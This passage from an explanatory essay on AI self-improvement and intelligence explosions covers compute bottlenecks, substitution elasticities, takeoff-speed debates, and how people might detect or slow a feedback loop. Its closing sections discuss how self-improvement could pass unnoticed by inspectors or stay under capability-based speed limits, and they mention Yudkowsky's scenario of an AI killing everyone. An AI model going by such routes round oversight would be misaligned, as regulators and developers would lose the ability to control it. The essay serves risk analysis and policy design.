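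Data is another possible bottleneck. In his paper for Forethought, Toby Ord points out that the available training data covers many fields poorly, especially those where knowledge depends on context or is hard to put into words. An AI could therefore be very intelligent and still have no way to learn certain skills. Others expect data to be less of a problem, because they think most algorithmic improvements get more out of the same data.

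People may also remain necessary for some of the work, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. In its model, the share of human-only tasks shrinks by μ% when the level of technology rises by 1%. Suppose, as an extreme case, that no task can make up for another and that AI does its own tasks instantly. If people must still do a tenth of the research and the whole staff moves to that tenth, research goes at most ten times as fast. Once the human share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times.

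In this case, research effort rises by μ% for every 1% rise in efficiency, so μ must exceed 0.83 for progress to accelerate in the growth model's example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. People can therefore slow research at every stage without stopping an acceleration, provided that AI takes over their remaining tasks fast enough. The model leaves out a possible shortage of chips for experiments.

### Complements and substitutes

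How much a shortage of one input matters depends on whether other inputs can make up for it. A careful researcher may need one experiment to learn what a careless colleague learns from ten, so more thought can replace some compute. But if every idea needs at least one test that uses a lot of compute, more thought eventually stops helping.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a company keeps its costs down by using 2% more compute per employee. The elasticity is then 2. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

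The usual formula for research effort F is

F = (αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where E is experimental compute, L is the thinking done by people or AI, and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F can never exceed α^(1/ρ) × E. Research on a fixed number of chips then has a top speed, even with infinitely many researchers.

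The table shows how much faster research would go if compute stayed fixed and labour grew, with α at 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, research would be nearly as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 as at an elasticity of 1. With a million times the labour, it would be about forty times slower at 0.83 than at 1. People could therefore learn little about where the process would end by observing the first tenfold increase.

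Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a self-improving AI on fixed chips would need. In terms of the return to research, λ/β, their conditions for an explosion are:

- If the elasticity is above 1, the return must exceed 1, as in the basic growth model.
- If it is exactly 1, the return multiplied by 1 − α must exceed 1. With a weight of two thirds on compute, the return must exceed 3.
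- If it is below 1, β must be negative, which means that improvements get easier to find as AI advances.

They consider a negative β fairly implausible, since it would allow an explosion even if a fixed number of people did all the research. In this model, whether an explosion on fixed chips is plausible therefore depends on small differences in the elasticity around 1.

### Two opposite estimates

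Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, they compared the compute each company used per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If companies bought much more compute per employee as compute became relatively cheaper, compute and labour were probably substitutes.

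They made the calculation in two ways and got contradictory results. One treats all research compute alike. The other counts "near-frontier" experiments, whose size keeps pace with the company's largest models. If a company's research chips and its training runs both grow tenfold, it has ten times as much compute but can run no more near-frontier experiments.

| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
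|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements. The two methods give different results because the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both cases the share of spending that went to staff fell. Companies bought far more compute as it got cheaper, which looks like substitution. They also kept paying for experiments that got more expensive, which suggests they could not do without them.

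Whitfill and Wu describe all the estimates with raw compute as evidence of substitution, but the last one, 0.89, is below 1. It is close enough to 1 to leave the question open. Taken literally, it would give a top speed of about 325 times today's if compute and labour had equal weights. An AI could improve enormously before reaching that limit.

The data are also weak. No company publishes how much compute it uses for experiments each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of those experiments fixed. A constant ratio other than a third would not affect either estimate. The companies' staff figures also include people who do no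 research.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between their two results. The raw-compute estimate uses somewhat better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed it so much. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive".

### Is compute a hard limit?

Researchers at Epoch AI argued for a hard limit using a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They argued that complementarity this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson translates this elasticity into a top speed of about six times today's and explains why he thinks the true limit is much higher.

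One of Davidson's main reasons is that he finds such a low limit hard to believe. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a laboratory today, they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, work with smaller models and optimise every piece of code. He finds it implausible that this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it would speed it up less than 30-fold. He does not trust figures from manufacturing because a washing machine factory has far less room for such improvements. He settles on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

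He also notes that most economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas in an explosion it would change by several orders of magnitude. Those estimates describe the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could also become more intelligent and think faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, though none of them had ever seen such a company.

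Over longer periods, economists tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms learn to organise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks. The economists' estimates are less relevant than they seem, because capital has usually become more plentiful relative to labour in growing economies, whereas in a software explosion labour would become plentiful while the number of chips stayed fixed.

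The top speed also depends on α, the weight given to compute, which Davidson sets at 0.5. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at 59% to 75% and use 67%. With that weight, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a top speed of 7.6 instead of 32, and 0.71 gives 2.8 instead of 5.7. Anyone who agrees with Davidson that top speeds below 30 are implausible would then need an elasticity of at least about 0.89.

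### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

If better algorithms let the same compute run more experiments, as Eth and Davidson argue, labour and experiments grow together. The condition for an explosion is then λ/β > 1 again, whatever the elasticity.

The argument fails if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better algorithms make both the experiment and the final model more capable for the same computation, but they do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments that a given stock of chips can run. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world's AI chips could run fell substantially over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the chip supply. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

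This is a good argument against the idea that progress needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments worldwide. It is weaker for the leading companies. Ho and Whitfill note that private companies own a growing share of large AI clusters, so the leading companies may have run at least as many near-frontier experiments as before. The past decade also can't show what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold with no additional chips.

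If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, a laboratory can run many more experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant advantage of this kind raises only the level of progress. If researchers can always learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but that number still stops growing when the supply of chips stops growing. The bottleneck eases over time only if AI gets better at predicting how large models will behave from ever smaller ones, or finds improvements that need no large tests.

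Davidson thinks one such route might be enough. An AI might improve the programs around a model, produce better data or choose its experiments more cleverly, and it could use whichever route needed the least compute. The formula for F leaves out this choice because it treats AI research as a single process. How much being able to choose helps depends on how much progress each route allows before it stops yielding gains.

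Ho and Whitfill are less optimistic than Davidson even without a hard limit. At an elasticity of 1, their two-thirds weight on compute puts all their central estimates for fixed chips below the threshold. They would rather settle the matter with experiments than with more modeling. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover, or test whether algorithms developed in small training runs also work in large ones. The hardest test, at the full size of the best AI models, would need as much compute as training one.

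As an easier first step, Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who decide every week how to allocate chips.

### One slow part can hold up the rest

A bottleneck can also lie inside the software. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of two algorithms whose computing costs add up, the overall efficiency A depends on the separate efficiencies A₁ and A₂:

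1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If both start at 2, A is 1. Suppose AI can improve only the second algorithm. Doubling A₂ raises A to 1.33, and doubling it again raises A to 1.6. After a hundredfold improvement, A₂ is 200, but A is only about 1.98, just short of its limit of 2.

The feedback weakens long before A₂ stops improving. At first, a 1% improvement in A₂ raises A by 0.5%. After A₂ has improved a hundredfold, another 1% raises A by only about 0.01%. A loop that started well above the threshold would therefore drop below it, even if the AI stayed just as good at improving A₂.

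If the AI then learned to improve the first algorithm too, doubling A₁ would raise A from 1.98 to 3.92, and improving A₁ a hundredfold would raise A to 100. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is very likely to be better at some parts of model development than at others. They think the largest gains may come where results take few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, whereas testing a new architecture takes far more.

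Some parts also have a low ceiling. If the low-level programs that run on a chip already use half of its theoretical capacity, no AI can make them more than twice as fast. Training methods may have far more room to improve, since past improvements have reduced the computation for some tasks by orders of magnitude. A company that saw rapid progress in one part of its software would therefore need to know how much of the total computation that part still used.

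### Acceleration in a few skills

The same can happen to an AI's capabilities, since the efficiency loops need only narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues give a separate condition for broad capability, which accelerates only if the sum of two quantities is above 1: the total strength of the efficiency loops, and the rate at which the effect of efficiency on broad capability changes as A rises.

For example, if the loops add up to 1.2, efficiency grows about 15% faster after each doubling. Suppose each doubling also reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capability by 19%, which makes the extra term −0.3. The sum is then 0.9, and the growth of broad capability slows by about 7% with each doubling. The AI would be prompt critical in its own field of research while its progress in medicine or management gradually slowed.

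Ord describes a more extreme version, in which a narrow measure goes to infinity and little else changes. When a system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability on those tasks has only risen to 100%. Similarly, an AI with an infinite time horizon on METR's test could do every task of that kind and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

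It is uncertain how long the gap between narrow and broad abilities would last. Tasks with checkable answers already include much of mathematics and programming, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that progress might eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check. An AI that excelled at AI research might find a better way to train on such tasks.

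### Buying a way past the bottleneck

The economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data, already operates inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Investors still fund much of the companies' research, however, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect. They can fund chips years before the revenue arrives, but can also withdraw while the AI is still improving.

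The wider economy shows little sign of this loop so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

Spending more money also does not remove the delay. A company can get more chips within weeks by outbidding other users or taking chips from its own customers, but this only reallocates existing chips and can't continue indefinitely. After that, the company has to wait for new factories, data centres and power supplies.

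The growth model shows how much this could slow progress. Suppose research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, and AI supplies as much labour as anyone can use. Research effort then grows only as fast as the supply of chips. If the return to research is 1 and the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, efficiency would eventually grow 3.3-fold a year too. That is close to the threefold growth that several studies find for recent years, when people did most of the research. Full automation would cause a burst of progress until compute became the scarce input, and progress would then return to roughly its old pace.

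Such an AI would not be prompt critical, even if its software could have improved very quickly with enough chips. Its progress could accelerate only if its income made the chip supply grow faster and faster, and then only at the pace of the hardware loop.

Burtsev considers a case in which physical infrastructure limits the AI that a developer can deploy but leaves the reproduction number unchanged. He uses two illustrative levels of capability, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI), and assumes that ASI needs a hundred times as much compute. If infrastructure grows by about 28% a year and can support eight times the compute needed for AGI when the software reaches that level, it never delays progress. If it can support only twice as much, the wait from AGI to ASI grows from about 12 years to nearly 16. But the supply of AI chips has recently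 grown much faster, at 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take less than four years, so the supply would delay this scenario only if its growth slowed a great deal.

### A limit on speed, then a limit on capability

Ord expects most intelligence explosions to reach both a minimum generation time and a ceiling on capability.

If every round improves the AI by the same proportion, the two limits produce four phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the rounds shorten towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, improvements become scarce and capability levels off.

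As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each round makes an AI 10% more capable, and that rounds last six months at first but get 10% shorter each time, down to a minimum of one week. The rounds take about 4.8 years to reach that minimum, by which time the AI is about 19 times as capable. The next 19-fold improvement takes only 31 weeks, and capability keeps doubling every 51 days until the ceiling starts to matter.

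The ceiling may not noticeably slow growth until late. In the simplest model of such a limit, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. An AI at 1% of the ceiling grows 1% more slowly than it would without one, at 10% it grows 10% more slowly, and at 50% it grows half as fast.

Ord lists several reasons why progress might level off:

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict chaotic events far ahead.
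- Physical resources are limited. The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than what physics allows with other technologies.
- Neural networks may likewise make much poorer use of compute than some undiscovered method.
- The AI may lack the data to learn certain skills.
- Weaknesses in the AI that started the process may stop it even earlier.

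Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself. People sometimes assume that only those limits could stop one, so they imagine an almost omniscient machine at the end. Different explosions could also stop at different levels, depending on the methods and data available to each.

### Burtsev's scenarios

In Burtsev's model, capability x starts at 0 and has a limit of 1. He places AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8 and varies a, the strength of the feedback from AI to research. Progress gets harder as x approaches the limit, so the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1 however strong the feedback is.

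The units of *a* depend on how far away the limit is, so the table also shows the factor by which feedback would have multiplied research productivity by the time the AI reached the limit. That column and the peak reproduction numbers follow from his formulas.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Research productivity multiplied by | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
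| 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 53 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 12 |
| 6 | 270 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 1.2 million | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Stronger feedback shortens the later interval far more than the earlier one, because its effects build up. At a = 0.5, the reproduction number stays far below 1, but ASI still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. At a = 3, the AI rises above the threshold for a while but falls below it again well before AGI. The interval of under six months requires the AI to stay above the threshold from AGI to ASI.

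These figures rest on values Burtsev chose for the strength of feedback, the position of the two levels and the rate at which research gets harder, so they are not forecasts. He says that no direct evidence settles these values. He set the time to AGI without feedback at 24 years to match expert surveys that put it around 2050. Without feedback, the second interval is always three times the first, which gives the 72 years. If AGI were 5 years away without feedback, the next interval would be 15 years.

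The limit need not be permanent either. In Burtsev's model, it applies to a particular approach to AI, and a new architecture or scientific discovery could move it further out. When an AI with a = 3 reaches ASI, its reproduction number has fallen to about 0.3. If a breakthrough then doubled the distance from the starting point to the limit, the number would rise to 1.8 and progress would become self-amplifying again. An AI might go through several explosions this way, with slow periods between them.

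### How far could software improve?

Nobody has measured how far current software is from its limits. In Forethought's earlier scenarios, software improves by anywhere from roughly a thousandfold to a millionfold or more before progress slows. In his note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. His estimate depends on the speed of the gain as well as its size, so software might be able to improve that much but take longer than a year.

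If efficiency tripled every year, a 100,000-fold gain would take about ten and a half years. If it grew tenfold every year, as in the most optimistic recent estimate, the gain would take five. To achieve it in one year, progress would have to average about ten and a half times its present speed in the first case and five times in the second. With the manufacturing elasticity and equal weights, progress could reach at most 5.7 times its present speed, which is too slow in the first case and barely fast enough in the second.

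A ceiling on AI self-improvement could be high. Ord points out that growth could follow an explosive curve only briefly and still cover many orders of magnitude before levelling off. If a system can already do AI research, even a thousandfold gain, the bottom of Forethought's range, would let the same chips do the work of a thousand times as many AI researchers.

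## Whether the threshold would be crossed without warning

If the same chips might soon do the work of a thousand times as many researchers, it matters how early people would notice. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that AI could become dangerous just beyond the point where it first becomes useful. Christiano expects AI to visibly speed up its own development before the speed-up becomes explosive.

### A margin of half a per cent

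Yudkowsky and Soares use Chicago Pile-1 as a warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and explain it further in the online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. A chain reaction is hardly useful until k reaches 1, but they write that the reactor explodes if k then rises by another 0.65%. Engineers therefore have to keep strengthening the reaction until it becomes useful, then stop strengthening it almost immediately.

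Fermi's team did without many precautions that people would now expect. The pile had no containment building, and it stood in the middle of a city because the building meant for it wasn't finished. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge at the university, avoided asking its president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the experiment was safe because Fermi had worked out in advance how the reaction would behave. He knew about delayed neutrons, took k to 1.0006 and went no further. Inspectors and rulebooks would have done little to protect a team that did not understand the reaction.

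Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test released three times the expected energy, because the designers had not realised that the bomb's lithium-7 would take part in the reaction. A similar surprise in Chicago might have pushed k to 1.02 before anyone could drop in more cadmium. But they think that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model his pile. They say that if experts cannot agree where the dangerous threshold lies, then nobody understands the process yet, and that is a reason to stop.

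The 0.65% figure is correct for uranium-235, but a small margin in k can be larger in practice than it sounds. Based on the figures for Fermi's pile, the last layer of bricks added between 0.0006 and 0.0012 to k, so prompt criticality was about five to ten layers away. A reactor also doesn't always explode beyond that point. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately pulse them past prompt criticality, and each pulse ends in a fraction of a second because k falls as the fuel heats up.

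The physics also gives no reason to expect such a narrow margin in AI. The gap between critical and prompt critical equals the contribution of the slow part of the loop. In uranium, that is the 0.65% of neutrons that are delayed. In the earlier example, better chips contributed 0.2 to the total return, so progress could sustain itself once software contributed 0.8, but it became prompt critical only when software contributed 1.0, a quarter more. Chips and staff have contributed so much to AI progress that the real gap may also be wide.

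A wide gap can still be crossed quickly. If the return from software grew by 10% a year, it would take over two years to rise from 0.8 to 1.0, but at 10% a month it would take ten weeks.

The warning is more convincing about how little we know. Fermi could predict from his foil readings which layer would make the pile critical, but published estimates of the return to research for language models range from 0.4 to 2.1. Without a better estimate, nobody can say how far away the threshold is, or whether AI has one of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

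### Mediocre before excellent

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (much of which is quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021) that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. His reasoning is partly economic. If someone can raise money for an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth raising half as much for one that could merely transform it. Developers and investors will pursue such profits, so AI should have large effects before it has overwhelming ones.

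Christiano predicts that world economic output will double over some four-year period that ends before the first single year in which output doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious next to the 3% or so that he takes as normal. He isn't certain this will happen, though. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's overview of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

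Gradual progress in this sense can still be fast. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Tom Davidson's model, which Alexander describes there, predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and will become significantly superhuman within another year.

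In another discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano pointed out that people can measure how well AI makes further AI progress without human input. He expected this ability to improve continuously. He thought that when AI took over from people, it would at first improve itself on the same timescale as they had been improving it.

This suggests that research differs from a subcritical pile, whose chain reaction cannot grow by itself. Human research already sustains its own growth, because its discoveries make the economy richer and provide better tools, both of which support more research. AI is joining that process, so its situation is more like that of a pile that delayed neutrons have already made critical. Becoming prompt critical would shorten a doubling time that people were already measuring.

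How much warning people would get depends on the generation time. In the example with software and chips, raising the return from software from 0.9 to 1.1 shortened the doubling time to 1.3 years with three-month rounds, but to 51 days with weekly rounds. The change is continuous in both cases, but with weekly rounds, anyone who waited for clear evidence might have only weeks left to act.

### Yudkowsky's reply

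Yudkowsky grants that a less capable AI will come first but sees no reason to expect it years earlier. In the transcript, he objects that a multiplication factor of 0.999 leads to very different behaviour from one of 1.001. He agrees that an almost critical pile existed before the first critical one, but says it came "one hour earlier".

He finds the same pattern in human history. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI. That is a very short time in evolutionary terms, so by analogy a mediocre self-improver might appear only a month, or even an hour, before a great one.

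Yudkowsky also thinks a small technical advance could lead to a large increase in an AI's resources. If an AI began to improve itself noticeably, its developer might give it ten times as many chips. He doesn't expect a warning from the world economy, because regulation and slow adoption would keep early AI from changing it much. In the future he considers most likely, output keeps growing by about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. He gives these scenarios mainly as counterexamples to the claim that gradual advances in technology must have gradual effects.

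His example of the two piles is correct, but the difference takes time to appear. At k = 1.001, the neutrons double about every 48 seconds. At 0.999, with no new neutrons from outside, they halve about every 65 seconds. After ten seconds, the first population has grown by about 16% and the second has shrunk by about 10%. After ten minutes, the first has grown about 6,000-fold and the second has shrunk to about 1/600 of its starting size. A smooth change in k therefore changes the growth rate smoothly, and only later produces an enormous difference in the number of neutrons.

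The phrase "one hour earlier" also leaves out the warning Fermi had. His foil readings had risen night after night, so someone who knew what to measure and how to interpret it could see criticality approaching. Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect similar signs from AI, but not to expect that anyone will interpret them correctly.

In Burtsev's basic model, a sudden investment in chips speeds up research without changing the reproduction number R. But extra chips can also raise R, for example by letting a laboratory test ideas that would otherwise have been lost. In that case, a company might cross the threshold by reallocating chips it already owned, with no new discovery for outsiders to notice.

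### A crossing that looks like ordinary progress

Burtsev's model supports Christiano's view that nothing needs to jump at the threshold. Near R = 1, a small lead of one laboratory over an otherwise identical one grows at a rate of about

s = vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ),

where vσ is again the rate at which progress makes research harder and τ is the delay. As R rises past 1, s passes smoothly through zero.

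Suppose vσ is 1 per year and the delay is half a year. In a year, a lead of 1% shrinks to 0.93% at R = 0.9 and grows to 1.07% at R = 1.1. If the lead is in algorithmic efficiency, the two results differ by less than a hundredth of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No existing test could detect that difference, so a laboratory could pass the threshold and look much the same as before.

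Fast progress can occur without crossing the threshold, because a loop below it can still multiply the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave it 8%. Even such a large increase would not show which side of the threshold AI was on.

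Total investment may mislead too. Burtsev compares three invented research environments, each with three laboratories or blocs of countries.

| Environment | Research effort | Sharing of improvements | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | weak | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | strong | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | uneven | 4.5 |

The environment with the least effort has the shortest interval between Burtsev's two illustrative levels of capability, because its three laboratories learn so much from each other. Each laboratory starts below the threshold on its own, so an inspector who checked them separately could declare them all subcritical while the group was above the threshold. The numbers are Burtsev's assumptions, but inspectors would face the same difficulty wherever laboratories depend heavily on each other's work.

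In his paper for Forethought, Toby Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion without strong assumptions about how returns will change, because later returns can offset earlier ones. Near the threshold, small differences lead to very different futures, and all measures of AI capability are rough and noisy. Ord therefore recommends also looking at whether returns are rising or falling and how much further the generation time could shrink.

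Whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure it. The ECI is roughly logarithmic, so exponential growth in efficiency can appear as steady progress on it. A company that promises to slow down if progress accelerates should decide beforehand which measure it will use.

Ord's result concerns growth to infinity, but people may need a warning about something much nearer, such as ten years of progress happening in the next year. Recent returns and delays are better evidence about the next year than about the distant future, though a discovery that suddenly raised the returns could still catch people by surprise.

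### What people could measure

Cunningham and colleagues propose tracking the strength of the feedback loop and extrapolating when it might pass 1. They call this "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether progress will become self-sustaining. On their current figures, each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 15% to reach the threshold, compared with an estimated 9% so far. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending, and how much AI contributes to their technical advances. They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model helps.

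Such a trial would have to be large to detect the crossing as it happened. Suppose a company randomly assigned research tasks to staff using either Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8, which is one ECI point better, and that task times typically vary by a factor of 2.7 either way. The company would need about 5,500 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 15% gain from a 9% gain. With models four points apart, about 340 tasks each would be enough, because the difference would build up over the four points. But the result would be an average over those points, and that average could still be below the threshold when the gain from the latest point was already above it.

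The method may also fail if self-improvement takes off. Its formula for the return to research is reliable only during steady growth, which Cunningham and colleagues do not expect to last in that case. The formula could then underestimate the return just as the loop was getting stronger.

Burtsev proposes measuring the three quantities that determine R over several development cycles. He would also measure how much laboratories gain from one another, which could reveal a danger that inspecting each laboratory separately would miss. He thinks changes in these quantities might be detectable before the most visible acceleration. But with a delay of half a year per cycle, three cycles take a year and a half. If R passed 1 in the first cycle, the trend might become clear only after a year of self-amplifying progress.

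Generation times, which Ord wants leading developers to report, should be much easier to measure. A developer knows how long its training runs take and when it starts using each new model for research. A sudden fall in generation time from three months to a week would be a strong reason for concern even if nobody knew the return. But reports on training runs would not cover an AI that improved mainly by changing its tools and instructions. They also would not show how much each round gained, and a developer could shorten its runs by training smaller models.

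### What a deliberate delay would do

Governments or companies could also slow the feedback on purpose. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase per month, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain kinds of self-improvement, but he does not argue for any of them.

A rule that made developers wait before using an improvement would act like delayed neutrons, which keep a reactor slow only while the chain reaction can't sustain itself without them. The rule would work well only if the improvements it didn't cover were too weak to sustain progress by themselves.

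Suppose that each improvement leads to 1.2 others of the same size, all within a week, and that a new rule then holds some of them back for review. The table shows how long the rate of improvement takes to double, depending on the share held back.

| Return held back | Return still arriving within a week | Doubling time with a three-month wait | Doubling time with a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
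| 0 | 1.2 | 27 days | 27 days |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 41 days | 51 days |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 63 days | 142 days |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 89 days | 267 days |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 145 days | 517 days |

If the fast improvements still return 1.1, extending the wait from three months to a year adds only ten days to the doubling time. If they return 0.7, the same extension more than triples it. A rule that covered newly trained models but not changes to the software around them might therefore achieve little. Regulators choosing what to cover would need to know how much of the return comes from each kind of improvement, and nobody has measured that.

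The rule also leaves the total return at 1.2, so progress would keep accelerating after the wait. If researchers kept collecting improvements during a long pause, the first model trained afterwards could include all of them at once. A pause that also stopped research would avoid this but would be harder to enforce.

Pausing AI development at a set level of capability has a different weakness. In Burtsev's model, the threshold for self-sustaining improvement depends on the whole development process, not on how capable the AI is, so an AI could cross it before reaching that level, or never cross it at all.

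A monthly speed limit would not require anyone to find the threshold, because it would apply to progress from any cause. It would still need a measure of capability that developers could not easily get around. If the measure covered general knowledge and office work, for example, an AI could become much better at AI research without breaking the limit. Regulators would also find out that a model had exceeded the limit only after someone had trained and tested it.

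Some delays arise without any such policy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations could slow an AI whose progress depended on new chips, but would do little to restrain one that could keep improving using the chips it already had.
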